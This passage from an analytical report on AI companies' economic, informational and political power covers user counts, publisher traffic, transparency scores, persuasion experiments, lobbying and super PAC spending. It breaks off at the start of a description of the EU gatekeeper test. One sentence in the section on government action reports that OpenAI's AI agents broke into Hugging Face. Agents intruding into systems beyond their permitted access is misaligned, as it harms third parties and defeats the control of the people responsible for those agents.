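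Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined only whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could investigate. In 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's deal with Anthropic fell below the size thresholds for review. In 2025 it found that Microsoft strongly influenced OpenAI's commercial policy without controlling it. Microsoft had held that influence for years, so there was no new merger to review.

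These findings support treating the partners as influential outsiders rather than controlling owners. But the findings all predate Anthropic's agreement to pay the three cloud companies at least $276 billion. Khan said in November 2026 that the stakes had created "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

### Absorbed, or bargaining as equals?

Siegler argues that large technology firms increasingly own the AI developers. He estimates that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia together own, or will own, a third of OpenAI. He thinks they have avoided controlling stakes only because control would alarm regulators. His account describes well who will receive the profits if the developers succeed, but it describes poorly who makes the decisions, since the co-founders and the trust can outvote every partner at Anthropic, and the Foundation controls OpenAI.

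The opposite reading is that developers with several suppliers now negotiate as equals. The best evidence is OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, in which OpenAI promised Microsoft $250 billion of business and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing capacity. Each company made a concession to get something it wanted from the other. OpenAI has since signed with Amazon, and Epoch AI also counts Google among OpenAI's newer suppliers.

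Anthropic depends more on Google than Google does on Anthropic. If they broke off relations, Alphabet would lose about 4% of its revenue and might quickly rent the chips Anthropic had been using to someone else. Anthropic would lose a major source of chips, one of its main sales channels and promised financing, and would have to replace the chips during a shortage. Anthropic has a stronger position with SpaceX and Broadcom because it is a very large customer of both.

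## Informational power: users, data and influence over what people learn

A developer that depends on its rivals for chips can still compete with them for the public's attention. More people use OpenAI's products in a week than use Google's Gemini app in a month.

Informational power covers reach, knowledge and influence on belief. Reach is how many people get answers from a company and how much they rely on it. Knowledge is what the company knows that others don't. Influence on belief is how the company's answers change what people think. Reach and knowledge are bases of power, so they show only that a company has an opportunity to use power.

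### Weekly users, monthly users and queries

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective" total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September, which appears to cover all the company's products, not ChatGPT alone. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier.

Anyone who uses a product in a given week also counts as a user for that month, so OpenAI had at least 1.2 billion monthly users and was ahead of the Gemini app. The two figures don't show by how much. If every Gemini user opened the app each week, OpenAI's lead in weekly users would be 20%. If each opened it on only one day a month, about 233 million would use it in a typical week, and OpenAI would have five times as many. Alphabet publishes no daily figures that would narrow this range. OpenAI's earlier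 claim of "more than one billion active users", quoted by CTV News, is vaguer still because it gave no period.

Google also answers questions outside the Gemini app, so Alphabet's reach is much wider than Gemini's user count suggests. WrittenlyHub's *Google AI Mode Crossed 1 Billion Users in 12 Months* repeats Google's figures of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, and 1 billion for AI Mode, its conversational search. But adding these figures to Gemini's would count many people more than once, and some people who see a summary scroll past it.

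Comscore, an audience-measurement firm, counted 76 billion searches on US desktop computers in the first quarter of 2026, or about 840 million a day. That was slightly fewer than a year earlier, but Xinhua reports that Google's search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Both can be true because Comscore's count excludes phones and other countries, and covers an earlier quarter than Xinhua's report.

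A search and a prompt (a message to an assistant) are also different units. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary searches. TV Technology's *Comscore's New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* gives an average of 4.9 prompts per conversation on ChatGPT and 7.1 on Microsoft's Copilot. If both assistants had the same number of conversations, a count of prompts would make Copilot look 45% larger than ChatGPT.

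ChatGPT's lead over Gemini varies with the measure:

| Measure | Period in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent with AI apps, OpenAI's figure | early in the year | about 80% | – |
| US prompts to seven assistants, Comscore | June | 50% | 30% |
| Market share, Sensor Tower | May | 46.4% | 27.7% |
| Preferred assistant of US users, YouGov | July | 33.7% | 18.2% |

The first row is derived from OpenAI's statement that people spent four times as long with ChatGPT as with all other AI apps combined. Rijo gives Comscore's share figures and notes that Comscore disclosed neither its panel sizes nor a margin of error. The other figures come from eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* and *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. The rows cover different countries and months, so the choice of measure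 explains only part of the variation between them.

Time spent is probably the best of these measures of attention. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* reports a projection by the research firm Sensor Tower that people would spend 36 billion hours on AI apps in the first half of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accounted for 89% of the time spent on AI assistants. But a company has less chance to shape someone's view of the world during an hour of fixing a spreadsheet than during five minutes of questions about an election.

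Users of the same product may get different answers. Since October, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, a smaller model, while subscribers can use stronger ones. In the European Union, reaching 45 million monthly users can trigger legal duties, but a user count doesn't show what those users read or whether they believed it.

### Default placement and traffic to publishers

Many people use whichever service their phone or browser offers first. The price a company will pay for that position is a rough measure of its value. In *United States v. Google* (2024), a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through agreements that made it the default. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default. It presumably expected to lose at least that much profit if a rival took its place.

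OpenAI has to persuade people to install or visit ChatGPT, whereas Google can put Gemini into products they already use. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products that supply data to its assistant or steer people towards Google's services, including Android, Chrome and Gmail. It lists 18 for Microsoft. The number of products is a crude measure, because Android alone matters far more than a dozen minor apps.

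Traffic to publishers is a closer measure of power because it shows what people do after they receive an answer. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

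In Dahl's terms, those two percentages would give the summary a power of 0.08 − 0.15, or −0.07, over whether people click on a result. The true effect may be smaller, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions it can answer briefly, and people may click less after such questions even without a summary. Google could measure the true effect by hiding the summary from a random group of users.

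AI Mode seems to send publishers even less traffic. WrittenlyHub cites data from the marketing firm Semrush showing that 92–94% of AI Mode sessions end without a visit to another site. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* that publishers have begun to track how often assistants cite them. A citation may help a newspaper's reputation, but it brings in no advertising revenue unless someone clicks.

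Suppose a newspaper gets 40% of its visitors from Google and that traffic halves. The newspaper loses a fifth of its visitors. It could block Google from using its articles, but if that also made it harder to find in ordinary search, it might lose the rest of its Google traffic too. Google can therefore influence what the newspaper accepts even without changing any reader's opinion.

### What a company knows that others don't

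In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) divides the data behind AI systems into a company's own data (including what its users create), data it licenses, material from the public web, and synthetic data from AI models. She argues that a company's advantage comes from combining these and from deciding who else may use them. Google, for example, can train models on YouTube videos, but has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms of service. Reddit, by contrast, sold access to its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI, so neither gained an exclusive source.

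User data can also improve a product, which attracts more users and produces more data. Sceptics whom Radsch cites reply that people use several services, that companies can often find substitutes for a rival's data, and that each extra record adds less than the one before. A calculation shows where that last objection holds. Suppose an assistant offers users two versions of an answer and records which they prefer. With n responses and opinion evenly divided, the standard error of the estimated share is

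√(0.25 ÷ n)

Suppose one company collects a billion responses showing which answers people prefer, and its rival collects 10 million. For a type of question that makes up one in a thousand, the larger company has a million responses and the rival has 10,000, giving standard errors of 0.05 and 0.5 percentage points. Both companies know well enough which answer people prefer. For a type that makes up one in a million, the larger company has 1,000 responses and the rival has 10, and the standard errors rise to 1.6 and 16 points. The larger company's advantage is therefore mostly in rare questions.

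Data about one person may be harder to replace. An assistant that remembers a user's allergies, employer and unfinished projects can be more useful to that user than a better model that knows nothing about them. Radsch notes that dominance is more likely when a service learns from all its users together and from each one separately.

Companies also know things about their models that outsiders do not. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, it initially gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google and those partners could therefore learn the model's strengths and weaknesses before competitors and most researchers. Publishing a model's test results only partly closes this gap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge a developer's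 claims.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what developers disclose about foundation models (general-purpose AI models) is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each they satisfy. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the five main sources of each type of training data.

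The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company to report on its own practices, but gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic. An AI agent helped them search, and they checked everything it found. Companies could clarify their practices before the scores became final.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95 for transparency, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic received 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall reflects a harder test, because the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new ones. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%.

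A low score on the index shows that a company discloses little, but it doesn't measure how valuable the undisclosed information is. Midjourney scored lower than Google, for example, but that doesn't mean it has more informational power. The index is more useful for identifying what outsiders cannot check. Developers disclosed least about training data, compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. OpenAI and Google earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

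### Experiments on persuasion

A randomised experiment can show influence directly because it compares people who talked to an AI model with similar people who did not. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three such experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had initially disagreed.

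Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. This weakens the claim that a company's data about its users gives it unusual power to persuade them, at least in a single conversation. The most persuasive methods worked largely by adding more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. Roughly 40% of the effect remained when the researchers contacted some participants again a month later.

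Chatbots have shifted voters' views less in the United States than in Canada or Poland. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

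AI models can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

These experiments show how persuasive a model can be when it is told to persuade and people are paid to listen. A company trying to influence an election would have to slant its assistant's ordinary answers without driving users away, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Suppose 5% of voters discuss an election with one company's assistant, and it changes the vote of 4% of them. That is 0.2% of all voters, enough to decide only a very close election. If half the electorate relied on the same assistant for political news, the figure would be 2%.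 The company's influence therefore depends on both how many voters use its assistant and how often it changes their votes, which nobody has yet measured in ordinary use.

### Errors in answers about the news

An assistant can mislead people without anyone intending it to. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and the separation of fact from opinion.

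The evaluators found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The audit measured the quality of answers, not their effect on readers. It also did not compare the answers with what the same people would have learned from a search engine or a newspaper. The journalists tested free versions in the spring of 2025, and all the companies have since released newer models, so the error rates are probably out of date. An audit like this would have to run every few months to show whether one company's mistakes or omissions consistently favour a particular side.

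### When an agent makes the choice

A chatbot usually suggests several hotels and leaves the choice to the user, whereas a personal agent can choose one and book it. Colville notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released such agents for consumers since mid-2026. He argues that if a few companies dominated, they could decide what people buy and which news they see, charge sellers high commissions, and favour partners and advertisers.

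How much an agent's owner could charge depends on what a seller would lose by refusing. Suppose a hotel makes $30 on each booking before commission. If it left the agent, a fraction r of the guests it now gets that way would still find it, directly or through another agent. The hotel is better off staying as long as the commission c satisfies

c ≤ 30 × (1 − r)

The agent can charge at most $3 a booking if 90% of the guests would still find the hotel without it, and up to $24 if only 20% would. This maximum doesn't depend on how many people use the agent. An agent with a billion users who also look elsewhere has less power over each hotel than a smaller agent whose users accept whatever it picks, although the larger agent may earn more in total.

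Colville accepts that the danger is lower when users can easily switch agents. There is good evidence that many people try several assistants. ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell from 70% to 50% in the first half of 2026 as people tried and adopted competing products (Keys, 2026, in *Comscore*). eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that Claude lost 36% of its users over the period measured, among the lowest rates for any assistant.

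This evidence is weaker for agents than for chatbots. Someone may have three assistants on a phone but always use the same one to book travel, leaving a hotel only one way to reach that person. An agent with access to a user's email, calendar and payment details also takes more effort to replace than a chatbot. OpenAI's falling share doesn't mean that people were leaving in large numbers, because its weekly users grew from 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in September. ChatGPT's largest rival is Gemini, whose owner, Alphabet, already controls a leading phone system, browser and search engine. Switching from ChatGPT to Gemini therefore reduces OpenAI's power but may add to Alphabet's.

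AI companies have begun to sell advertisers access to people who ask for recommendations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Comscore tracks sponsored ChatGPT ads as hotel presence hits 24% in May* that the proportion of hotel-related ChatGPT prompts with sponsored links rose from 6% to 24% in three months. These figures measure how often the links appeared, but not how many people booked a different hotel because of them. OpenAI could find out by hiding the links from a random group of users and comparing their bookings with those of other users. Regulators and competitors can't run that test, so OpenAI can learn far more about its influence than they can.

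## Political power: spending, access and results

AI developers such as OpenAI have to follow the rules regulators write, so they have good reason to influence governments. They can do so directly, by lobbying officials, donating to campaigns or hiring former government staff. They can also benefit from their structural position, when a government avoids upsetting them because it needs their investment, technology or services. Finally, they can shape how officials and voters understand an issue. Public records cover direct action much better than the other two, so most published comparisons of political power compare budgets.

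### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

US law requires organisations that lobby federal officials to report each quarter how much they spent, on which subjects and through whom. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* compiles these reports and puts total lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion. Adding up the reports would give $6.16 billion, because a company's own figure should include its payments to outside lobbying firms, which report the same money as fees. LegiList avoids double counting by taking the larger of the two figures for each organisation and year.

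| Company | US, 2025 ($ millions) | US, first half of 2026 ($ millions) | EU register, 2025 (€ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 | more than 10 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 8.8 | 4.2 more than in 2023 |
| Alphabet | 13.1 | 6.5 | – |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 5.3 | 2 more than in 2023 |
| Anthropic | about 3.1 | 3.5 | – |
| OpenAI | more than 1.1 in the first half | 2.2 | – |

The 2025 figures for the four large firms come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Anthropic's comes from Quartz (2026). Most of the 2026 figures combine two quarterly reports from Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (both 2026). The half-year totals for OpenAI and Anthropic come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

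Meta spent about six times as much on lobbying as OpenAI in the first half of 2026, but the AI developers' budgets are growing much faster. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, almost the same as in the third quarter of 2025.

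Lobbying totals for the same company can differ even when they come from official filings. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios gives $2.9 million for Google, while Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives $4.1 million for Alphabet. One count may include subsidiaries or outside lobbyists that the other leaves out.

European totals vary even more. Euronews (2025) reports €49 million a year for ten large spenders in the technology sector. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the whole sector at €151 million, with 890 full-time lobbyists. LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) gives €73 million, counting only the biggest companies and associations. All three draw on the EU's Transparency Register. Daniel Freund (2026), a German member of the European Parliament,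 notes that registration is not legally mandatory and that there are no effective sanctions, so the entries are less reliable than US filings.

US filings have gaps too. Each report gives one amount for all the subjects a client lobbied on, so Meta's reported spending covers child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but any such estimate depends on how the analyst treats reports that cover several subjects. Companies can also lobby through trade associations. The US Chamber of Commerce has reported $1.4 billion in lobbying spending since 2007, more than any other client, but that total doesn't show how much any technology company contributed.

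The number of lobbyists is a rough indicator of access. Issue One (2026) counted 324 working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), Meta alone had about one for every six members of Congress at the end of 2025. Lobbying filings also list lobbyists' past government jobs, so they can be used to count some of the former officials a company has hired. But a former official who advises on strategy without contacting anyone in government may never appear in them.

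### AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

US companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Two networks of super PACs dominated the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. One, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

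Published totals for AI money in politics range from $79 million to $265 million, mainly because they count different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports spending on congressional races, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyses federal filings for the primaries. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what companies and wealthy individuals gave, including to groups that hide their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) repeats Leading the Future's self-reported total.

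| What the figure covers | Amount ($ millions) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments through super PACs, by July | at least 265 | Quartz |
| Gifts to super PACs and groups with hidden donors, by September | more than 180 | Campaign Legal Center |
| Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates, by April | more than 140 | Axios |
| Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate seats | 79 | Stan |
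| Spending by the two networks on primaries | 50.7 | Sledge |
| Spending by the two networks for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | 21.3 | Sledge |

Some of the money donors committed or gave was never spent on campaigns. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank. The $79 million also leaves out state elections. Issue One (2025) reports that Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own super PACs, including Meta California. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future funded a committee supporting a candidate for governor of Florida. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a non-profit linked to Public First. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections, so such gifts can influence politics without appearing as campaign spending.

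The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the total at $27 million, $19 million of it from several groups supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the safety bill and told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

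Leading the Future could count the candidate's defeat as a win, but the seat went to another supporter of the law the group disliked. It is also unclear how much the group's advertising mattered. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who noticed that the group didn't celebrate and took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat.

Win rates are an especially poor measure of a committee's influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI groups, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If the money had made no difference and the odds in each competitive race had been even, they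 would still have been expected to win 83 of the 92 races, or 90%.

The AI groups' election records call for the same caution. According to a count published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. For the general election, the group put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost.

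Losses don't prove that the spending had no effect either. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so Republican candidates with AI backing may have lost by less than they would have without it. Legislators might also vote more cautiously because they fear being targeted next. One could test this by comparing how members with safe and vulnerable seats voted on AI before and after the Manhattan primary. If fear of super PACs matters, the vulnerable members should have changed their votes more.

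### Structural position

A company with structural power may get what it wants without lobbying. The usual indicators measure how much a government depends on the company, through its share of investment, jobs or tax revenue, or the number of public services that run on its technology. The data come from economic statistics, company accounts and procurement records.

Investment is probably the AI industry's strongest structural advantage. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had capital expenditure of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to between 2% and 3% of US output for the quarter. Some of that money went abroad or paid for imported equipment, so the total overstates the contribution to the US economy. The investment still gives a president who wants economic growth a reason to approve power lines and data centres quickly. Singh and Reuel add that governments competing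 with other countries may shield their AI companies from competition law or give them priority for chips and electricity.

Investment gives a company more political influence while it can still invest elsewhere. A developer choosing between two states can ask both for tax relief. Once it has built a data centre, it can't move the building, and the state it chose can bargain harder over water or electricity prices. A company's plans for its next site may therefore be a better guide to its present influence than the amount it has already invested.

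A government that needs investment may still refuse a company's demands, and so may its voters. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. A data centre's benefits spread across a country, while its neighbours live with the noise and the demand for power, so national investment figures can be a poor guide to local decisions.

### Shaping how people understand an issue

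The AI Now Institute argues that large technology firms strengthen their position partly by "co-opting political processes and media narratives". Researchers can look for evidence of this in opinion polls, news archives and legislative records. For example, if developers begin to describe state safety laws as a gift to China, researchers can count how often legislators use the same argument before and after that point.

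A shared phrase is weak evidence of influence by itself, because a company and a senator may both have taken it from somewhere else. A passage copied from a company's unpublished briefing would be stronger evidence, but such briefings rarely become public. Groups that pay for research or advertising also don't always reveal their donors.

Polling suggests that companies have not persuaded the public about data centres. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building them in their area. The companies' framing could still have persuaded the officials who decide, which a national poll wouldn't detect.

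### Why spending is a poor measure of power

A company may spend more on politics because it is in trouble. In 2025 Meta spent more on US lobbying than any other company, and Axios describes it as a frequent target of scrutiny from both parties. A rival under less scrutiny would have less reason to hire lobbyists, so a ranking by spending would make it look weaker.

Lobbying is also cheap compared with these companies' revenue. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on it in the second quarter of 2026, less than two cents for every $100 of revenue. Ten times as much would still have been less than 20 cents per $100, so its lobbying budget is a poor measure of how much influence it could buy.

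Adding up an industry's spending is misleading when its members disagree. In the Manhattan primary, supporters of stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as their opponents, although the head of one advocacy group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The two networks' spending partly offset each other, and neither got its preferred candidate or policy simply by spending more.

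### Testing for results: the attempt to override state laws

One way to look for influence is to compare what a company said it wanted with the final law. Researchers call this preference attainment. If positions on an issue can be placed on a scale, the company's score is

attainment = 1 − |final law − company's wish| ÷ |starting point − company's wish|

A score of 1 means the company got everything it asked for, and 0 means the law is no closer to its wishes than at the start. The score is negative if the law moved in the opposite direction.

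The attempt to stop US states from regulating AI is a useful test. TechCentral.ie calls it the industry's top legislative priority and reports that OpenAI has pushed for it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House bill scored 1 for a developer that wanted exactly this. Senators then negotiated a five-year compromise, which would have scored 0.5. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the final score was 0. A second attempt in Congress failed later that year.

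Anthropic's score depends on how one describes its position. It opposed freezing state laws unless Congress adopted adequate federal safeguards, so the Senate's decision gave it what it wanted. But 99 senators voted the same way, and most would surely have done so without Anthropic, so the score again has Dahl's chameleon problem of counting agreement with the outcome as influence.

Tracing how a provision changed can help show whether the industry influenced lawmakers or they already agreed with it. A researcher collects successive drafts, then looks for meetings, letters or proposed wording that came shortly before each change. The ten-year ban's appearance in the House bill is a more promising place to look for the industry's influence than the final vote. A developer's request for the ban, dated before the first draft, would be good evidence of influence if the sponsor had previously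 shown no interest in the idea, but much weaker evidence if the sponsor had favoured a ban for years.

The search for political results should also cover what happens after Congress has voted. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Early in 2026, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reports that Fiefia refused to give up the issue, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won election to the state Senate. The industry's aims therefore made more progress with the president than with Congress. It is unclear how far developers persuaded the administration and how far it already agreed with them.

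Another method compares similar bills that companies did and did not lobby on. Suppose states consider 100 AI safety bills and developers lobby against half of them:

| Type of bill | Passed with lobbying | Passed without lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 40 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Mild | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All | 13 of 50 (26%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |

Bills the developers lobbied against were 28 percentage points less likely to pass than other bills. Part of this gap arose because the developers mostly opposed strict bills, which were less likely to pass anyway. Among bills of the same type, the gap was 10 points, or −0.10 in Dahl's measure. Even that figure could be wrong if the bills differed in some other way, such as the sponsor's seniority. The comparison could also understate or hide the effect of lobbying, because companies may ignore hopeless bills and fight those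 most likely to pass.

This method needs many comparable bills, and federal AI legislation offers few completed cases. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, but most bills die whether or not anyone lobbies against them. The method suits state legislatures better because they often consider similar bills at about the same time.

### Peers of presidents, or supplicants

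Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined national leaders at the 2026 G7 summit in France. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026) that the leaders treated them "like peers". He argues that AI companies are turning wealth into political influence, and that every US politician learned from the Manhattan primary what they might risk by opposing these companies.

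The invitation is good evidence of access that most companies would want. It is weaker evidence of power, because a government may invite executives to question them, to use their expertise or to be photographed with them. Assessing their power would require comparing what the executives asked for with what the leaders then agreed to. Mukunda also assumes that giving the companies a seat leaves everyone else with less power, but a government that learns something useful about AI at such a meeting may regulate the technology better.

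Mukunda compares the companies with the East India Company, noting that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned shares in it or were paid by it. Financial ties like these may be a better measure than invitations. Members of Congress have to disclose many of their investments, so researchers could count how many own shares in Anthropic and check whether they vote differently on AI.

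ITIF argues that the technology executives at Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration were supplicants "kissing the ring" of a president who could harm them. It says that companies that controlled their regulators would not have faced competition cases under both Trump and Joe Biden. Campaign Legal Center, by contrast, argues that the AI industry's donations around the inauguration clearly won it favourable policies.

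A company could donate to gain influence or to appease the government, and the size of the donation doesn't reveal which. Later policy changes are better evidence of influence. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists federal support for data centres and the end of a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China among the policies that favoured the industry. ITIF's argument doesn't rule out influence on those decisions, because a government can sue a company over competition and still follow its advice on exports. But both policies also suited an administration that wanted investment and export revenue, so their adoption doesn't prove that donations secured them.

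### When governments act against developers

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state blames inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI's importance to California's economy did not deter the state from suing. Whether California can change how OpenAI builds or tests its models depends on whether a court orders changes or OpenAI makes them to avoid an order.

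A company can also be fined without changing its behaviour much. A $5.2 billion European fine reduced Alphabet's cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, but it equalled about a tenth of the company's capital expenditure that quarter. Alphabet can afford such fines, so their size is a poor measure of a regulator's power. A better measure would be how much the company changes the conduct that led to the fine.

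Delaying a product is a more direct exercise of power. Axios reports that the government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model in 2026. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model sooner, the government changed the company's behaviour, however briefly. Trump has since signed an executive order asking companies to allow a 30-day government review before they release models, but the review is voluntary. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, called it insufficient. Because a developer can refuse the review, its agreement is weaker evidence of government power than a delay it tried to avoid.

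The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government and an AI developer can each have power over the other. Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, and the department has not got its way on that point as long as Anthropic maintains its refusal. Mukunda describes the two sides as "at war" over the issue. He also cites reports that the US used Anthropic's systems in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which suggests that the government found them valuable.

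Anthropic's power over the Pentagon depends on whether the Pentagon can buy what it wants elsewhere. OpenAI has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and works with the defence company Anduril on countering enemy drones. The contract is worth at most 2% of what OpenAI earned in the third quarter of 2026, so losing it would hardly hurt the company financially. If OpenAI or another developer agreed to supply models for autonomous weapons, Anthropic would still control how the Pentagon may use Claude but would have little say over which weapons the Pentagon builds.

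## Combining indicators: legal thresholds and composite indices

Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI, OpenAI used more compute at the last count, and Alphabet spends more on lobbying than either. A single verdict on which companies are powerful requires combining measures like these. A legal threshold does this by requiring a company to meet every condition in a set. A composite index rescales several indicators, weights them and combines them into one score.

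Legal thresholds and composite indices can give different results for a company that is strong on one measure and weak on another. Suppose a law applies to companies with at least €10 billion of revenue and 50 million users. A company with €200 billion of revenue and 49 million users would not be covered. An index might instead express each figure as a multiple of its threshold and average the two. The same company would score (20 + 0.98) ÷ 2, or about 10.5, while a company that exactly met both conditions would score 1.

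### The EU's test for gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It covers only certain kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains the numerical test, which has four conditions:

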